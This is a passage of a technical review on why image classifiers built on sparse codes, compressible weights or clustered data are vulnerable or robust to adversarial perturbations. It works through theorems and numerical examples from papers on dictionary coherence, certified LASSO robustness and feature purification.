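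Suppose a dictionary contains two pairs of near-duplicate atoms. The atoms in each pair are ten degrees apart, and the two pairs are orthogonal to each other. Image A uses both atoms of the first pair, and image B uses both atoms of the second. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the difference between A's atoms changes A's code by 0.81, as before, but doesn't change B's code. A perturbation of the same ℓ2 length, divided equally between the two differences, changes each code by 0.57. With k such pairs, each used by different images, the change per image falls to 0.81/√k. This is the same square-root penalty as in the theorem about normals, where m is now the number of dimensions spanned by the images' weakest directions.

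This penalty is severe when supports are random. In Weitzner and Giryes's synthetic data, each signal uses 50 of 500 atoms, so two signals share only five on average. If the coder is given the supports, the worst perturbation for one signal should damage another about as much as random noise does, which is roughly a thirteenth as much as it damages the first. Any part of a perturbation outside the span of an image's own atoms does not affect its code, so a direction that damages many such codes would tend to overlap with many atoms. That favours the dictionary's strong directions over u_min.

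The sign of the perturbation also matters. With an ℓ1 penalty, moving from d₁ towards d₂ damages the code of an image that uses d₁ but has little effect on the code of one that uses d₂, so a fixed perturbation can't damage both.

The weak directions could still agree in two situations. The first is when natural images reuse the same atoms. If most photographs need a few overlapping atoms for smooth shading, for example, a perturbation aimed at those atoms could damage most of their codes. The second is when the perturbation has an ℓ∞ budget. Unlike under an ℓ2 budget, adding a damaging pattern to one part of the image then doesn't reduce the strength available for patterns elsewhere. With small atoms, such as 7 × 7 filters, an attacker could fill the whole image with these patterns at full strength. However, only a few patterns fit in each place, and different images may use different atoms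 there.

Weitzner and Giryes didn't measure how far the directions agree across images. One could do so by computing the weakest direction of D_S for each photograph and stacking them in a matrix, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with normals. Singular values that fell quickly would show that the images share weak directions. If the leading directions also matched those of the normals, the dictionary would be a plausible source of universal perturbations.

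### Sparse weights are not sparse codes

Sparsity in a network's weights can also create universal weaknesses, through a separate mechanism. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that are easy to compress because a few parts of each layer dominate. Here, a list of numbers is compressible if keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero loses only a small fraction τ of its norm. A few neurons dominate a layer when the sizes of its weight matrix's rows are compressible, and the matrix is close to low rank when its singular values are compressible.

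A layer with 400 singular values, all equal to 1, has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 20. If training concentrates the same norm in four equal singular values, each becomes 10, and the layer amplifies a perturbation along any of the four corresponding input directions ten times as much as before. A layer with weight matrix W maps an image x plus a perturbation δ to Wx + Wδ, so before the nonlinearity the perturbation adds the same Wδ for every image.

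Barsbey and colleagues bound the largest singular value of a layer of width h by

‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − τ)/(1 − γ)) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

where γ measures how unequal the k largest singular values are. Multiplying such bounds across layers, with corrections for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up, limits how fast the network's internal representation can change. For a two-class classifier, this limit in turn bounds the extra loss that an attack can cause.

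The bound can be very loose. For the four equal singular values, it gives 100, although no singular value can exceed the Frobenius norm of 20. An upper bound also can't prove that a network is fragile, but Barsbey and colleagues derive lower bounds with similar implications. In a network with two hidden layers, the predicted and measured effects of attacks had a correlation of 0.947.

Their experiments on universal perturbations are stronger evidence. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to concentrate weight in fewer neurons while holding each layer's Frobenius norm fixed. The networks became more vulnerable to both image-specific and universal perturbations. Raising the norm without encouraging concentration increased only the vulnerability to image-specific perturbations. A ResNet18 showed the same pattern. Training against universal perturbations also made the dominant weights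 more equal than training against ordinary attacks did.

The images were the same throughout, and so was any dictionary that describes them. Vulnerability to universal perturbations therefore depends on how a network's weights are distributed as well as on the data. The dictionary may still matter, because training on natural images may determine which directions the layers amplify.

The two accounts use "sparse" for different things. In sparse coding, the code of an image has few non-zero entries, and vulnerability comes from small singular values of the dictionary. In Barsbey and colleagues' networks, a few neurons or singular values dominate the weights, and it is the large singular values of the layers that make the network vulnerable. A network can have either property without the other, so evidence that pruned or low-rank networks are fragile doesn't show that sparse codes are. The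 kind of sparsity in the weights also matters, since encouraging individual weights to be zero offset some of the harm from dominant neurons but not the harm from dominant singular values.

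## When sparse coding resists attack

Some researchers use sparse coding as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and a few have proved that classifiers built on sparse codes give the same labels under attack. These proofs are compatible with Weitzner and Giryes's results because the proofs hold only when the atoms overlap little, each image needs few of them, and the coder is insensitive to changes as small as the perturbation. The fragile codes in the earlier examples violate at least one of these conditions.

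### A guarantee for labels

Romano and colleagues consider a two-class linear classifier that scores a sparse code α as w·α + b and picks the class by the sign of the score. They assume that the classifier labels every clean image correctly, with a score whose absolute value is at least the margin M. An attacker adds a perturbation of length at most ε, and the coder returns the sparsest code that reproduces the perturbed image to within ε.

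Suppose the true code has at most k non-zero entries. It reproduces the perturbed image to within ε, so the sparsest code that does so has at most k entries too. The reconstructions from the two codes both lie within ε of the perturbed image, and therefore within 2ε of each other. The codes themselves differ in at most 2k entries. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order 2k with constant ρ, the distance between the codes is at most 2ε/√(1 − ρ). The score changes by at most ‖w‖₂ times that distance, so the label can't change if

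M > 2ε‖w‖₂ / √(1 − ρ)

The constant ρ is generally intractable to compute for a given dictionary, but it is at most (2k − 1)μ, where μ is the mutual coherence. Substituting this gives a stricter condition that is easy to check:

k < ½(1 + (1/μ) · [1 − (2ε‖w‖₂/M)²])

Without noise, this is the classical limit of ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms. The limit falls as ε grows, and once 2ε‖w‖₂ reaches M, the theorem no longer applies to any code. With more than two classes, M becomes the smallest lead of the correct class over any other, and the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors replaces ‖w‖₂. Adding a class can increase that distance but never reduce it.

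For the two atoms ten degrees apart, the small singular value that makes the code fragile also weakens the theorem's guarantee. If the score is the first coefficient minus the second, the classifier distinguishes d₁ from d₂ with a margin of 1. For codes of one atom, √(1 − ρ) is the smaller singular value of the pair, 0.123. The theorem then guarantees the label for perturbations of length up to 0.044, half the distance at which OMP limited to one atom swaps the two atoms. If the atoms were perpendicular, the guarantee would extend to 0.35.

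The theorem doesn't require the coder to find the correct support, because only the change in the score matters. But its bound can be very conservative, because it uses the length of w and ignores its direction. Suppose the score is instead the sum of the two coefficients minus 0.5. Exchanging the atoms then doesn't change the score, and the labels of d₁ and d₂ survive any perturbation shorter than 0.25, though the theorem guarantees them only up to 0.022.

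### Thresholding and basis pursuit

Romano and colleagues also analyse two practical methods. Layered thresholding is the forward pass of an ordinary ReLU network. Layered basis pursuit solves a LASSO problem at each layer and passes the resulting code to the next.

For one layer, the error of the thresholded code is at most

√k · (ε + (k − 1)μ|α_max| + β)

where α_max is the largest coefficient and the threshold β must exceed kμ|α_max| + ε. This bound doesn't go to zero when the noise does. Overlapping atoms still distort each other's inner products, and the threshold still shrinks every coefficient.

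LASSO corrects for both the overlap and the noise. If the code has at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries and β is 4ε, LASSO activates no wrong atoms and estimates every coefficient to within 7.5ε, so the error goes to zero as the noise does. Unlike the condition for thresholding, this one doesn't depend on the ratio of the smallest coefficient to the largest.

For a dictionary with a coherence of 0.05 and codes with four coefficients between 1 and 2, thresholding finds the correct support if there is no noise, but its error bound is at least 1.4. That is too large to guarantee the label of a classifier with a margin of 1 and weights of length 1, even for clean inputs. The LASSO's error bound is 15ε for a perturbation of length ε, which guarantees the label up to a length of 0.067.

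Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022) generalise the LASSO result in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*. For any c between 0 and 1, if the penalty β is ε/(1 − c), the code may have up to c · ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, with each coefficient off by less than 2ε/(1 − c). Setting c to ⅔ gives the same limit on the number of atoms as before, with a slightly better error bound of 6ε. The main trade-off is that allowing more atoms requires a larger penalty and weakens the guarantee.

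The guarantees for both methods weaken with depth. In layered basis pursuit, each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 times the square root of the local number of atoms. With four atoms, that is a factor of 15 per layer, or 3,375 after three layers. The theory gives a reason to prefer basis pursuit, but no useful guarantee for a deep network.

Romano and colleagues tested thresholding and basis pursuit against FGSM attacks, using the dictionary and classifier that had generated the data. With 40 atoms in 100 dimensions, the two methods performed about equally well. With 150 atoms, basis pursuit was clearly more robust, and the bound for thresholding fell to zero because the coherence was too high.

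Romano and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network with basis pursuit had as many parameters as its ordinary counterpart but repeated the coding step in its first three layers. On all three datasets, it kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network as the FGSM budget grew. The comparison doesn't isolate the coding method, because they trained each network separately and the two learned different dictionaries. On the CIFAR datasets, the last four of the seven layers were also ordinary in both networks.

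### The encoder gap

Romano and colleagues' theorems assume that every image is an exact combination of a few atoms from a known dictionary. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) replaces this assumption with a quantity measurable on any image.

An atom enters LASSO's code only if the absolute value of its inner product with the residual reaches β. Its slack is the amount by which that value falls short of β, so atoms in the support have zero slack. The encoder gap τₛ is the smallest slack among the atoms that remain after excluding the s atoms with the least slack. If τₛ is large, all but s atoms are far from entering the code.

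A perturbation of length ε can change an atom's inner product with the residual in two ways. It changes the image itself, which contributes at most ε, and it changes LASSO's reconstruction, which also moves by at most ε. If τₛ exceeds 2ε, the atoms outside the chosen s therefore stay out. The codes before and after the attack use the same s atoms at most, so the restricted isometry property of order s, with constant ρₛ, limits the change in the code to ε/√(1 − ρₛ). The label can't change if

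ε ≤ min( τₛ/2, M√(1 − ρₛ)/c )

Here M is the correct class's lead for the given image, and c is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. One can try every s and keep the best result. A larger s leaves more slack but also allows groups of atoms with smaller singular values.

For the near-duplicate atoms with β = 0.1 and input d₁, the second atom has a slack of only 0.0015, so setting s to 1 certifies the label only for perturbations up to length 0.0008. Setting s to 2 allows both atoms into the code, and since this dictionary has no others, only the margin limits the certificate. If each atom has its own class, with its coefficient as the score, the certificate reaches 0.078. The dominant atom changes at 0.087, so the certificate covers about 90% of the true distance.

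In a larger dictionary, the slack of an atom can't exceed β, so the certified radius can't exceed β/2 unless s includes every atom. A stronger penalty allows a larger certified radius, but it also removes information that the classifier may need.

Sulam and colleagues found positive encoder gaps with learned dictionaries on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but they computed certified accuracy only on MNIST. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within a given radius. They trained models with β = 0.2 and β = 0.3, which cap the certified radius at 0.1 and 0.15 respectively. The theory assumes images of length at most 1, so these caps are 10% and 15% of the maximum image length.

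On 200 test digits, the certified accuracies were comparable to those from randomised smoothing, a method that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common predicted label. The model with the stronger penalty had larger certified radii. Unlike the guarantee from randomised smoothing, this certificate needs no change to the model and holds with certainty. It covers every ℓ2 perturbation within the radius, whatever attack produces it.

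The MNIST dictionary, however, has only 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so it isn't overcomplete. The training loss also penalised overlap between atoms. Both choices favour stability and remove much of what makes the dictionaries in Weitzner and Giryes's experiments fragile.

Sulam and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the average loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones. For n pixels, p atoms and m training images, its leading term is about √((n + 1)p/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. With this dictionary and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the term is about 1.8, so the bound is no use for an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

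### Fifty atoms in 250 dimensions

Each of Weitzner and Giryes's synthetic signals is a sum of 50 out of 500 Gaussian atoms in 250 dimensions, which is far more atoms than these theorems allow. The inner product of two atoms is typically about 0.06 in size, but the largest among nearly 125,000 pairs is close to 0.3. For μ = 0.3, the classical limit of ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 2.2, so it covers codes of at most two atoms. The limit for LASSO, ⅓(1 + 1/μ), is about 1.4, so it covers codes of only one atom.

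Choosing the atoms more carefully wouldn't help enough. By the Welch bound, the coherence of p atoms in n dimensions is at least √((p − n)/(n(p − 1))), which here is 0.045. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would have a classical limit of 11 atoms. Covering 50 would require a coherence below 1/99, which is impossible for a dictionary of this size.

The coherence theorems are so strict because they must hold for every possible support. Average-case theory considers typical supports. For a Gaussian dictionary of this shape, it predicts that minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers almost all codes of up to about 96 atoms from exact data. Codes of 50 atoms are well within that limit. Once a coder has the correct 50 atoms, a perturbation of length 0.3 can change the code by at most about 8% of its typical length.

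An 8% change in the code may be several times what noise would cause and still be too small to alter a label. Weitzner and Giryes compare attacks with noise of equal norm, but their synthetic test includes no classifier, so it can't show whether an attack would alter the label. The stability theorems instead compare the change in the code with a classifier's margin.

Their LASSO settings also violate the conditions on the penalty. For a perturbation of length 0.3, Szeghy and colleagues' version of the theorem requires a β of at least 0.9 when c is ⅔. Their largest value, 0.0001, is 9,000 times too small, and even the most generous reading of it, 0.025, is 36 times too small. The encoder gap doesn't cover this perturbation either, since with β = 0.0001 it could certify a radius of at most 0.00005.

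A larger penalty would not have protected these signals. Their coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, so if the atoms were nearly perpendicular, a penalty of 0.9 would set about 63% of the coefficients to zero. The theorem would then allow an error of up to 1.8 in each coefficient, which exceeds the magnitude of 93% of them. Sparse coding can provide robustness only if the coefficients that matter are much larger than the perturbation.

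### A sparse coder that resisted transferred attacks

In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) found a case where attacks on networks failed against classifiers built from sparse codes. If such attacks exploit weaknesses that sparse codes share, they should have worked on these classifiers too.

Springer and colleagues' model has several layers of sparse coding. Active units suppress others that represent the same part of the input, and each layer also receives feedback from the layer above. The model learned to reconstruct photographs of faces together with images of the people's names. They then trained a linear classifier on its top layer to recognise the actress Halle Berry and tested it on 150 photographs, half of which showed her.

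Applying FGSM repeatedly to the convolutional network DenseNet121 produced adversarial images that lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, InceptionV3, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 much more than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation did. The sparse-coding classifier was about as accurate on the adversarial images as on the originals.

Its internal representation hardly changed either. The average change in its top layer was 0.05, measured in units of the average standard deviation of its activations, compared with 0.44 for ResNet50 and 0.68 for MobileNetV2. But this stability can't fully explain the result, because InceptionV3's top layer changed by only 0.08, no more than under noise, and the attacks still lowered its accuracy.

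Training data may explain part of the difference. DenseNet121 and the four networks it fooled had all learned from ImageNet before Springer and colleagues fine-tuned them on faces, but the sparse coder had not. The attacks may have transferred because of features the networks learned from ImageNet, rather than because ordinary networks are generally weaker than sparse coders. A convolutional network trained only on the faces would have been a useful control.

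Springer and colleagues could still fool the sparse coder with perturbations built from its own gradient, which they estimated by changing one pixel at a time. They conclude that the model depends on different features from those convolutional networks use. Their result is therefore evidence of poor transfer and counts against the idea that all models of natural images share the same weak directions.

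### Attacks on the defended model

A perturbation made for another model is a weak test of a defence, because the attacker ignores the defence. Other studies computed attacks on the defended model itself, though often with a simple method.

Cazenavette and colleagues designed deep pursuit to prevent errors from building up in layered basis pursuit. It minimises the sum of all layers' reconstruction errors and penalties, so each layer's code also has to suit the layers after it. One can write this as a single LASSO problem with one large dictionary, and the stability of the result depends on that dictionary's coherence.

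In tests on CIFAR-10 with FGSM attacks, deep pursuit needed several iterations to match layered basis pursuit in a plain network. With skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, it did better almost immediately. Most of the gain in robustness came around or after the time training accuracy levelled off. In an ordinary network, robustness fell as training continued.

This test and Romano and colleagues' image tests are limited evidence of robustness because they use FGSM, which takes a single step. Repeating the coding step makes a network's output a more complicated function of its input, and that alone could make the network resist FGSM while leaving it vulnerable to PGD.

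A simpler defence is to make the image sparse before an ordinary classifier receives it. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) describes a front end that expresses the image in a wavelet basis, keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. If the attacker ignores the front end, this reduces the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier with random weights to roughly K/N of its original size, where N is the number of pixels. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker knows about the front end. A trained classifier may also benefit less, because the front end keeps the image patterns that the classifier has learned to use.

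The tests used MNIST, with a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and a convolutional network for all ten digits. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.12 and 0.25. The front end kept 2% of the coefficients for the linear classifier and 3% for the network.

| Accuracy under attack | Linear, no defence | Linear, front end | Network, no defence | Network, front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | not tested | not tested | 19.45% | 89.75% |
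| Attack that ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% | 8.87% | 88.76% |
| Attack that accounts for the front end | 0% | 94.62% | 8.87% | 84.04% |

The last row comes closest to a test of the defended model, but its attack assumes that the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients the front end keeps. Under this assumption, the front end is a fixed projection and the attacker can work out the best perturbation for it. The test leaves out attacks that try to push a harmful coefficient into the top K or a useful one out of it, which is the same kind of exchange that made OMP fragile in the two-atom example.

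The front end also avoids the weakness that Weitzner and Giryes describe, because the theory behind it assumes an orthonormal basis, which has no weak directions.

Steunou and colleagues tested another kind of front end, based on principal component analysis (PCA), which projects images onto the directions in which they vary most. Sparse PCA limits each direction to a few pixels. It differs from sparse coding because the features it produces need not be sparse, even though the projection is. They trained a small nonlinear network on each kind of projection, using MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The networks using sparse PCA lost accuracy more slowly than those using ordinary PCA under both white-box and black-box attacks.

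Their theory explains this better for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can change a feature by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its direction. For a direction of length 1, that sum is 28 if the weight is spread evenly over 784 pixels and 7 if it is spread evenly over 49. An ℓ2 attacker can change the feature by up to ε in both cases, because only the direction's length matters. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also lowers the ℓ2 bound, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular directions of length 1, so the largest singular value of its projection is 1. Sparse PCA's directions also have length 1 but needn't be perpendicular, so its largest singular value is at least 1.

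Sparsity can also describe how a network represents classes. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks whose units responded more or less selectively to particular classes. The less selective networks were more vulnerable to white-box FGSM and PGD attacks but more robust to ordinary image corruptions, with accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images up to 4% higher. Because the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions, a defence's success against one kind of disturbance is poor evidence about how it will handle the other.

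Szeghy and colleagues later attacked basis pursuit itself with repeated FGSM steps. Their synthetic dictionary had 300 atoms in 100 dimensions, arranged in groups of four, and each signal used eight groups, or 32 atoms. Basis pursuit had low accuracy even without an attack, and its accuracy fell quickly as the attack budget grew. Average-case theory suggests that the signals used slightly too many atoms, since the limit for typical codes is about 30 for a Gaussian dictionary of this shape.

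A version of basis pursuit that was given the groups, and so selected or rejected four atoms together, classified every signal correctly under small perturbations, but it too failed under larger ones. The group structure helped because it left far fewer possible supports, but nobody knows the true groups for a photograph.

On MNIST, Szeghy and colleagues learned a dictionary of 256 atoms and divided them into 32 groups. The sparse coder most robust to direct attack passed only each group's overall strength to the classifier. This representation doesn't change when activity shifts between atoms in a group, as long as the group's overall strength stays the same. A transformer that imitated this coder had the highest accuracy at large perturbation budgets, but they had computed the perturbations on the coder, not the transformer, so its advantage may mean only that the attack transferred poorly.

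## What networks learn from sparsely coded data

If a dictionary's atoms are all perpendicular, it has no weak directions, and a small change to an image changes its code by the same amount. Weitzner and Giryes's explanation therefore gives no reason for a classifier of such images to be fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training can still produce a fragile network from such data. In their theory, gradient descent makes each neuron slightly sensitive to every atom.

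### A network trained on perpendicular atoms

Each input in their model has the form

x = Mz + ξ

where the columns of M are d perpendicular atoms of length 1, z is a sparse code and ξ is noise. Allen-Zhu and Li call the atoms features. About k entries of z are non-zero, where k is less than √d, and each has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is y = sign(w*·z), with all entries of w* similar in size, so each active feature votes for one of two classes and no feature dominates. The results also hold if the atoms overlap slightly, but perpendicular atoms rule out overlap as the cause.

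The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weights with the input and outputs zero unless the size of the result exceeds a threshold. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and uses the sign of the sum as its prediction.

One good solution uses a separate neuron for each feature, with a threshold of about 1/(2√k). The thresholds block weak signals, so the network resists any ℓ2 perturbation much shorter than 1/√k. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so a perturbation of length about 1/√d can make it misclassify an input.

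Ordinary training comes close to the good solution. Up to scale, many neurons end up with weights of the form

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ᵢMᵢ

where the sum runs over all features except j, and constant factors are left out. The sum is the dense mixture. Each feature in it has a tiny weight, but there are d − 1 of them. (Here k is the number of active features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025), which builds on this theory, misreads it as the number of image classes.)

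### A numerical example

Suppose there are 10,000 features, 50 are active in each input, and every entry of w* is 1. A neuron then has weight 1 on its own feature and 0.005 on each of the others. Take a noiseless input of length 1 in which 28 features have the coefficient 0.141 and 22 have −0.141. The sum of the coefficients is positive, so the correct output is positive.

The dense mixture hardly affects a neuron's response to this input. It overlaps with only about 50 active features, whose positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so it adds about 0.004 to a response of size 0.141.

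Lowering all 10,000 coefficients by 0.0003 gives a perturbation of length 0.03 and changes each active coefficient by only 0.2%. A neuron's own feature lowers its response by 0.0003, but the mixture lowers it by 0.015 because 9,999 tiny changes add up in the same direction. Across the 50 active neurons, the output falls by about 0.77, which is enough to change the label.

| Output of the network | With dense mixtures | Without them |
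|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Dense perturbation of length 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Worst perturbation of length 0.03 | −0.16 | 0.21 |

Random noise of length 0.03 typically changes the first network's output by less than 0.01. A sparse coder with the same thresholds would resist the dense perturbation, since it would still find the right 50 atoms and nearly the right coefficients. The network's vulnerability to this perturbation therefore comes only from what it has learned.

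The mixtures matter only if enough features are active. A perturbation along the dense direction changes the output by roughly k²/√d times the perturbation's length. Without mixtures, the worst perturbation changes the output by about √k times its length. The dense direction has the larger effect only when k, the number of active features, exceeds the cube root of d, the dimension of the data. For data with 3,072 dimensions, the same as a CIFAR-10 image, k must exceed about 15. The model's upper limit on k is √d, which is about 55 here.

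### How the mixtures form

A step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights along an average of y·x over the inputs that activate it, in which inputs the network classifies badly count more. In a vote among 50 features, each feature agrees with the outcome slightly more than half the time. The average of y·x therefore has a small component along every w*ᵢMᵢ, and these components add up to the direction Mw*.

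The large component instead arises because a few neurons happen to start slightly more aligned with one feature than with the others, and training amplifies this difference. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the mixture would accumulate even if every neuron started with its ideal weights. It accumulates even when the noise is too strong for a linear classifier along Mw* to work, because a gradient step depends only on whether a small move lowers the loss. Training on clean inputs then does little to remove it.

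Two attacks already use the direction Mw*. When the classes are equally common, the average of y·x is half the difference between the class averages, and Tramèr and colleagues shifted handwritten digits along this direction. The classification version of Dict-Attack also returns it when the atoms are perpendicular and the classifier on codes has weights w*. An attack built from a dictionary can therefore fool a network even if the dictionary has no weak directions.

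### What the theorems guarantee

Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems for k = d^0.36. They assume slightly more neurons than dimensions, small random initial weights, and a number of training examples that grows polynomially with d. Training adjusts only the hidden weights, while the output weights stay fixed and the thresholds rise on a preset schedule.

After ordinary training, the error on clean inputs goes to zero as d grows. But moving each input by −τy along the unit vector in the direction of Mw* makes the network misclassify nearly all of them, for any τ of at least 1/k^(0.5+10c), where c is a small positive constant. This result holds even with unlimited data, so overfitting can't be the cause.

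The second theorem concerns adversarial training of this already trained network. If that training uses a one-step gradient attack, the network becomes robust to all ℓ2 perturbations up to length 1/k^(0.5+c), including ones found by stronger attacks. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. Allen-Zhu and Li call the process feature purification because it mainly removes the mixtures.

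The two lengths in these theorems differ by a factor of k^(9c), which is only 6% for k = 1,000 and c = 0.001. The version for ℓ∞ attacks has a wider gap. Leaving out small constants in the exponents, ordinary training fails at a budget of 1/k², while adversarial training protects the network up to 1/k^1.75. For k = 1,000, the second budget is more than five times the first. This version also requires, roughly, that each atom involve only a few pixels.

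### A proof of transfer

The damaging perturbation depends on the dictionary, w* and the input's label, but not on the network. It therefore fools every network trained on this data, regardless of its random initial weights. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that this explains why attacks transfer in practice. The perturbation is the same for every input in a class, and its sign reverses between the two classes.

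The theorem proves that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attacker working on one network will find it. In the numerical example, an attacker using the gradient at the input would come close to finding it, because that gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the dense direction. The proof also covers only networks of one architecture trained in one way on the same distribution. The paper doesn't test one network's perturbations on another.

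### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of purification in AlexNet and two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. These results for a ResNet-34 give accuracy under attack, with accuracy on clean images in brackets:

| Training | ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) |
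| Adversarial, from ordinarily trained weights | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |

Starting adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network did no harm, which supports the theorem's assumption about the starting point but doesn't show that the weights barely moved.

To test that, they trained part of a ResNet-34 in the ordinary way, then adversarially, while keeping the earlier layers fixed. They used "purification" to mean that most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, but very little similarity to the initial random weights. They report that the network fitted this pattern. (In the numerical example, removing the mixture leaves a similarity of 0.89.) However, they stopped adversarial training as soon as the network reached a target accuracy, because individual neurons' weights might change too much if training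 continued. They therefore found that a small change can be enough for robustness, but not that adversarial training always produces only a small change.

The theory also predicts that attacks on an ordinary network combine many features, while attacks on a purified network combine few. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li used LASSO to reconstruct 100 images, along with perturbations from an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using the adversarially trained network's first-layer filters as the dictionary. The images had sparser codes with these filters than with the ordinary network's filters. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network also had sparser codes than those from the ordinary network, and they looked more like real images.

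This comparison favours the adversarially trained network. Its input gradient is always a combination of its own first-layer filters, which also served as the dictionary. Perturbations of the ordinary network are combinations of different filters, so they might need longer codes even if they were equally simple. A fairer test would use a dictionary learned from photographs, independently of either network. The visual resemblance to images doesn't depend on the dictionary, but it doesn't measure sparsity.

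### What adversarial training should change

The two accounts make different predictions about adversarial training. If attacks exploit a dictionary's weak directions, a network can become robust only by responding less to those directions. It can then no longer tell some near-duplicate atoms apart, which should reduce accuracy if the labels depend on those distinctions. If attacks exploit dense mixtures, removing the mixtures should barely reduce accuracy, and in the theorems the clean error still goes to zero.

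The ResNet-34 lost between 10 and 22 percentage points of clean accuracy under the two ℓ∞ budgets. Weak directions could explain that loss, but so could a network or training set too small for the harder task. Dense mixtures alone don't explain it.

The weight changes would be better evidence. In the dense-mixture account, every neuron loses a component along the same direction, or along up to nine shared directions when there are ten classes, so a matrix of the neurons' weight changes should have only a few large singular values. In the weak-direction account, the changes should lie along directions where the dictionary's singular values are small. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the weights changed, but not whether the changes shared a direction.

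Dict-Attack still lacks a comparison between perturbations along Dg and along (Dᵀ)⁺g. That comparison could also distinguish the dense-mixture account from the weak-direction account without adversarial training. The average of y·x lies roughly along Dg, so dense mixtures should make networks more vulnerable along Dg than along (Dᵀ)⁺g. The weak-direction account predicts the opposite.

Adversarial training can also simplify a network's gradients for reasons unrelated to sparse data. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analysed an objective closely related to adversarial training with weight decay. They let the amount of data and the width of a two-layer network grow while the attack budget shrinks. In that limit, the best solution is a classifier that minimises a weighted sum of its complexity and the average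 size of its input gradient, among all classifiers with the lowest possible error.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient's size is measured by its ℓ1 norm, which favours gradients that involve few pixels. For ℓ2 attacks, it is measured by ordinary length, which doesn't favour sparsity. Removing dense mixtures fits this result, since it shortens the gradient from 26 to 7 in the numerical example. But Lunk and colleagues don't assume that images have sparse codes, so sparse gradients after ℓ∞ training are weak evidence for purification. Their theorem also describes the best solution, not the path of gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether training starts with mixtures to remove.

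Adversarial training may not preserve every feature, either. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that small models that represent more features than they have dimensions dropped more features under adversarial training than under standard training.

### Shared directions in clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for clustered data. Each input is one of K cluster centres plus Gaussian noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The centres all have the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. This is an extreme case of sparse coding in which every input uses a single atom.

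Frei and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Earlier work had shown that once such a network fits its training data well enough, the direction of its weight vector converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Frei and colleagues show that every such network classifies new inputs accurately but is vulnerable to small perturbations. In d dimensions, with cluster centres of length √d and a fixed share of the K clusters in each class, a perturbation of length around √(d/K) changes the predicted label of nearly every input.

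The perturbation lies along Σ yⱼμⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is its label. This is again the direction of the average of y·x. Apart from its sign, which depends on the input's label, the perturbation doesn't depend on the input or on the network's width or initial weights. Frei and colleagues therefore connect it with both universal perturbations and transfer. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already found such a shared perturbation, but only for training points that were nearly perpendicular to each other.

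A robust network can classify the same data just as well. One such network has one neuron per cluster, each active only for its own cluster, and a perturbation must have length at least √d/8 to change the network's label.

An example with 100 perpendicular centres of length 1 and no noise shows where the difference comes from. A linear classifier with weight vector Σ yⱼμⱼ gives each centre a score of 1 or −1, but the vector has length 10, so a perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 can change any centre's label. A classifier that picks the nearest centre resists perturbations of length up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

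Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that ReLU networks are fragile because their neurons learn the average of each class's cluster centres instead of the individual centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for a network with a fixed output layer, assuming perpendicular centres and small initial weights. The theorem requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as K^10, where K is the number of clusters, so it applies only when there are very few clusters relative to the dimension.

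### The same data, a robust network

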